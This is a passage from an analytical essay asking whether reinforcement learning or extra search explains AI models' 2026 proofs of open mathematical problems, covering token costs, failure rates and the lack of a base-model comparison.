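These models can't have copied the answers, because nobody had them. Sharpening could still explain the discoveries, because a proof that is new to mathematics can be one the base model would write once in a thousand attempts, even if nobody had sampled it that many times. Conversely, a problem can be beyond the base model without being a great challenge to human knowledge, as the Manufactoria puzzles were for the model that Sun and colleagues started from.

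The proofs differ in how far they seem to depart from a model's pretraining data. The unit-distance construction uses tools that, according to OpenAI, were well known to specialists in algebraic number theory, but it was surprising that they applied to a question about points in the plane. Few people know both fields well, so a model pretrained on both might make the connection without any reinforcement learning.

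The Riemann proof stretches known methods much further. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account. Stepanov's older argument proves a related statement using multiplicity, which counts how many times a function equals zero at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Ideas from a simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate multiplicity by chaining theta lifts, an established operation in number theory. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X. The proof resembles, on a vastly larger scale, the experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to chain familiar steps into longer sequences than they had practised.

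The Unique Games proof looks hardest to trace to earlier work. It depends on a code, a way of writing information as a long string so that a few random checks reveal errors. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, calling the code "completely new" and "bizarre". She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help.

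Most of the October results also needed more than finding one lucky example. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in the release, 78 of them settled by counterexamples. Most of the others were settled by general proofs, which have to cover every case.

### How much search the results took

The developers have disclosed more about search than about training. In May, OpenAI said that its model was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no training specifically for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. The October 6 announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model behind the Unique Games proof, but it gives the average computation per result, equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

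Leech and colleagues very roughly convert those three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. When Yue and colleagues gave a base model 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, it would have written about a million tokens in total if its answers were as long as the two they print. A successful attack on an open problem therefore used only about 1 to 20 times as many tokens as those attempts at one AIME problem.

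However, the tokens were organized very differently. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. An agent that works for hours can return to an earlier idea, check a lemma and try again, whereas 1,024 separate answers can't build on each other. Such an agent does much of its searching inside a single attempt, as in the chains of checking and revising that Setlur and Kumar describe.

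The model also failed far more often than it succeeded. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems, and the release includes 372 of them, about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes only 63% of those 372 as fully solved. If the failures took as long as the successes, the model used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per published result.

People did part of the search for the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and guided Claude to a setting where they might work, though he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs 41 days, from one of the OpenAI results of October 6 to the finished argument on November 16. The proof therefore built on another laboratory's AI discovery as well as a person's judgement.

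Members of the OpenAI team behind an earlier olympiad model told Scientific American that letting it think for hours gave "surprising gains". This is evidence that search contributes a great deal, but the model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made the extra hours useful.

### The missing comparison

To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, a laboratory would have to give the same problems and the same amount of search to the same pretrained model without the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcements of May and October 6 report no such test. After checking the unit-distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation, but this varied the search, not the training.

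The test would be affordable, because running the base model once on each of the 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million, at $100 to $1,000 per attempt. If the base model solved none, its average success rate would almost certainly be below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. The trained model's rate of about 9% would then be more than 120 times higher.

Suppose instead that the base model solved 1% of the problems. If it had that chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve

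1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

of them, slightly more than the trained model managed. Reinforcement learning would then have saved a factor of ten in computation without adding any reach. In practice, the base model would probably have a fair chance on some problems and none on others, so the laboratory would need to run the extra attempts to find out.

Such a test would avoid one weakness of pass@k on contest problems like AIME, where a model can get the right answer by guessing. The base model can't guess a complete Lean proof, so each of its successes would be a real solution.

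Choosing the base model is harder. A model straight from pretraining may not follow instructions, use tools or keep working for three hours, so it might fail for those reasons rather than because it lacks the mathematics. Some fine-tuning would fix that, but the examples would have to be written by humans. Training on a reasoning model's solutions would bring in the effects of that model's reinforcement learning, and distillation widened coverage in the tests by Yue and colleagues. The pretraining data may also be contaminated, since recent text collections probably include a lot of writing by models trained with reinforcement learning.

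Existing comparisons of base and trained models use much smaller models and easier problems. With enough tries, a base model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems, but not on the Manufactoria puzzles. Either result could hold for a frontier model working on an open conjecture.

### Research without a proof checker

Progress on open conjectures doesn't guarantee progress in research that has no proof checker, such as inventing better ways to train AI models. Williams suggests that both could advance together, because improving AI models seems to require similar mathematical optimization. But Williams also suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

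A faulty proof fails in Lean, but a training method can look better than it is because of chance or a badly chosen comparison, and each experiment takes time and money. This weaker feedback would make it harder for a model working on training methods to correct its own mistakes during a long attempt.
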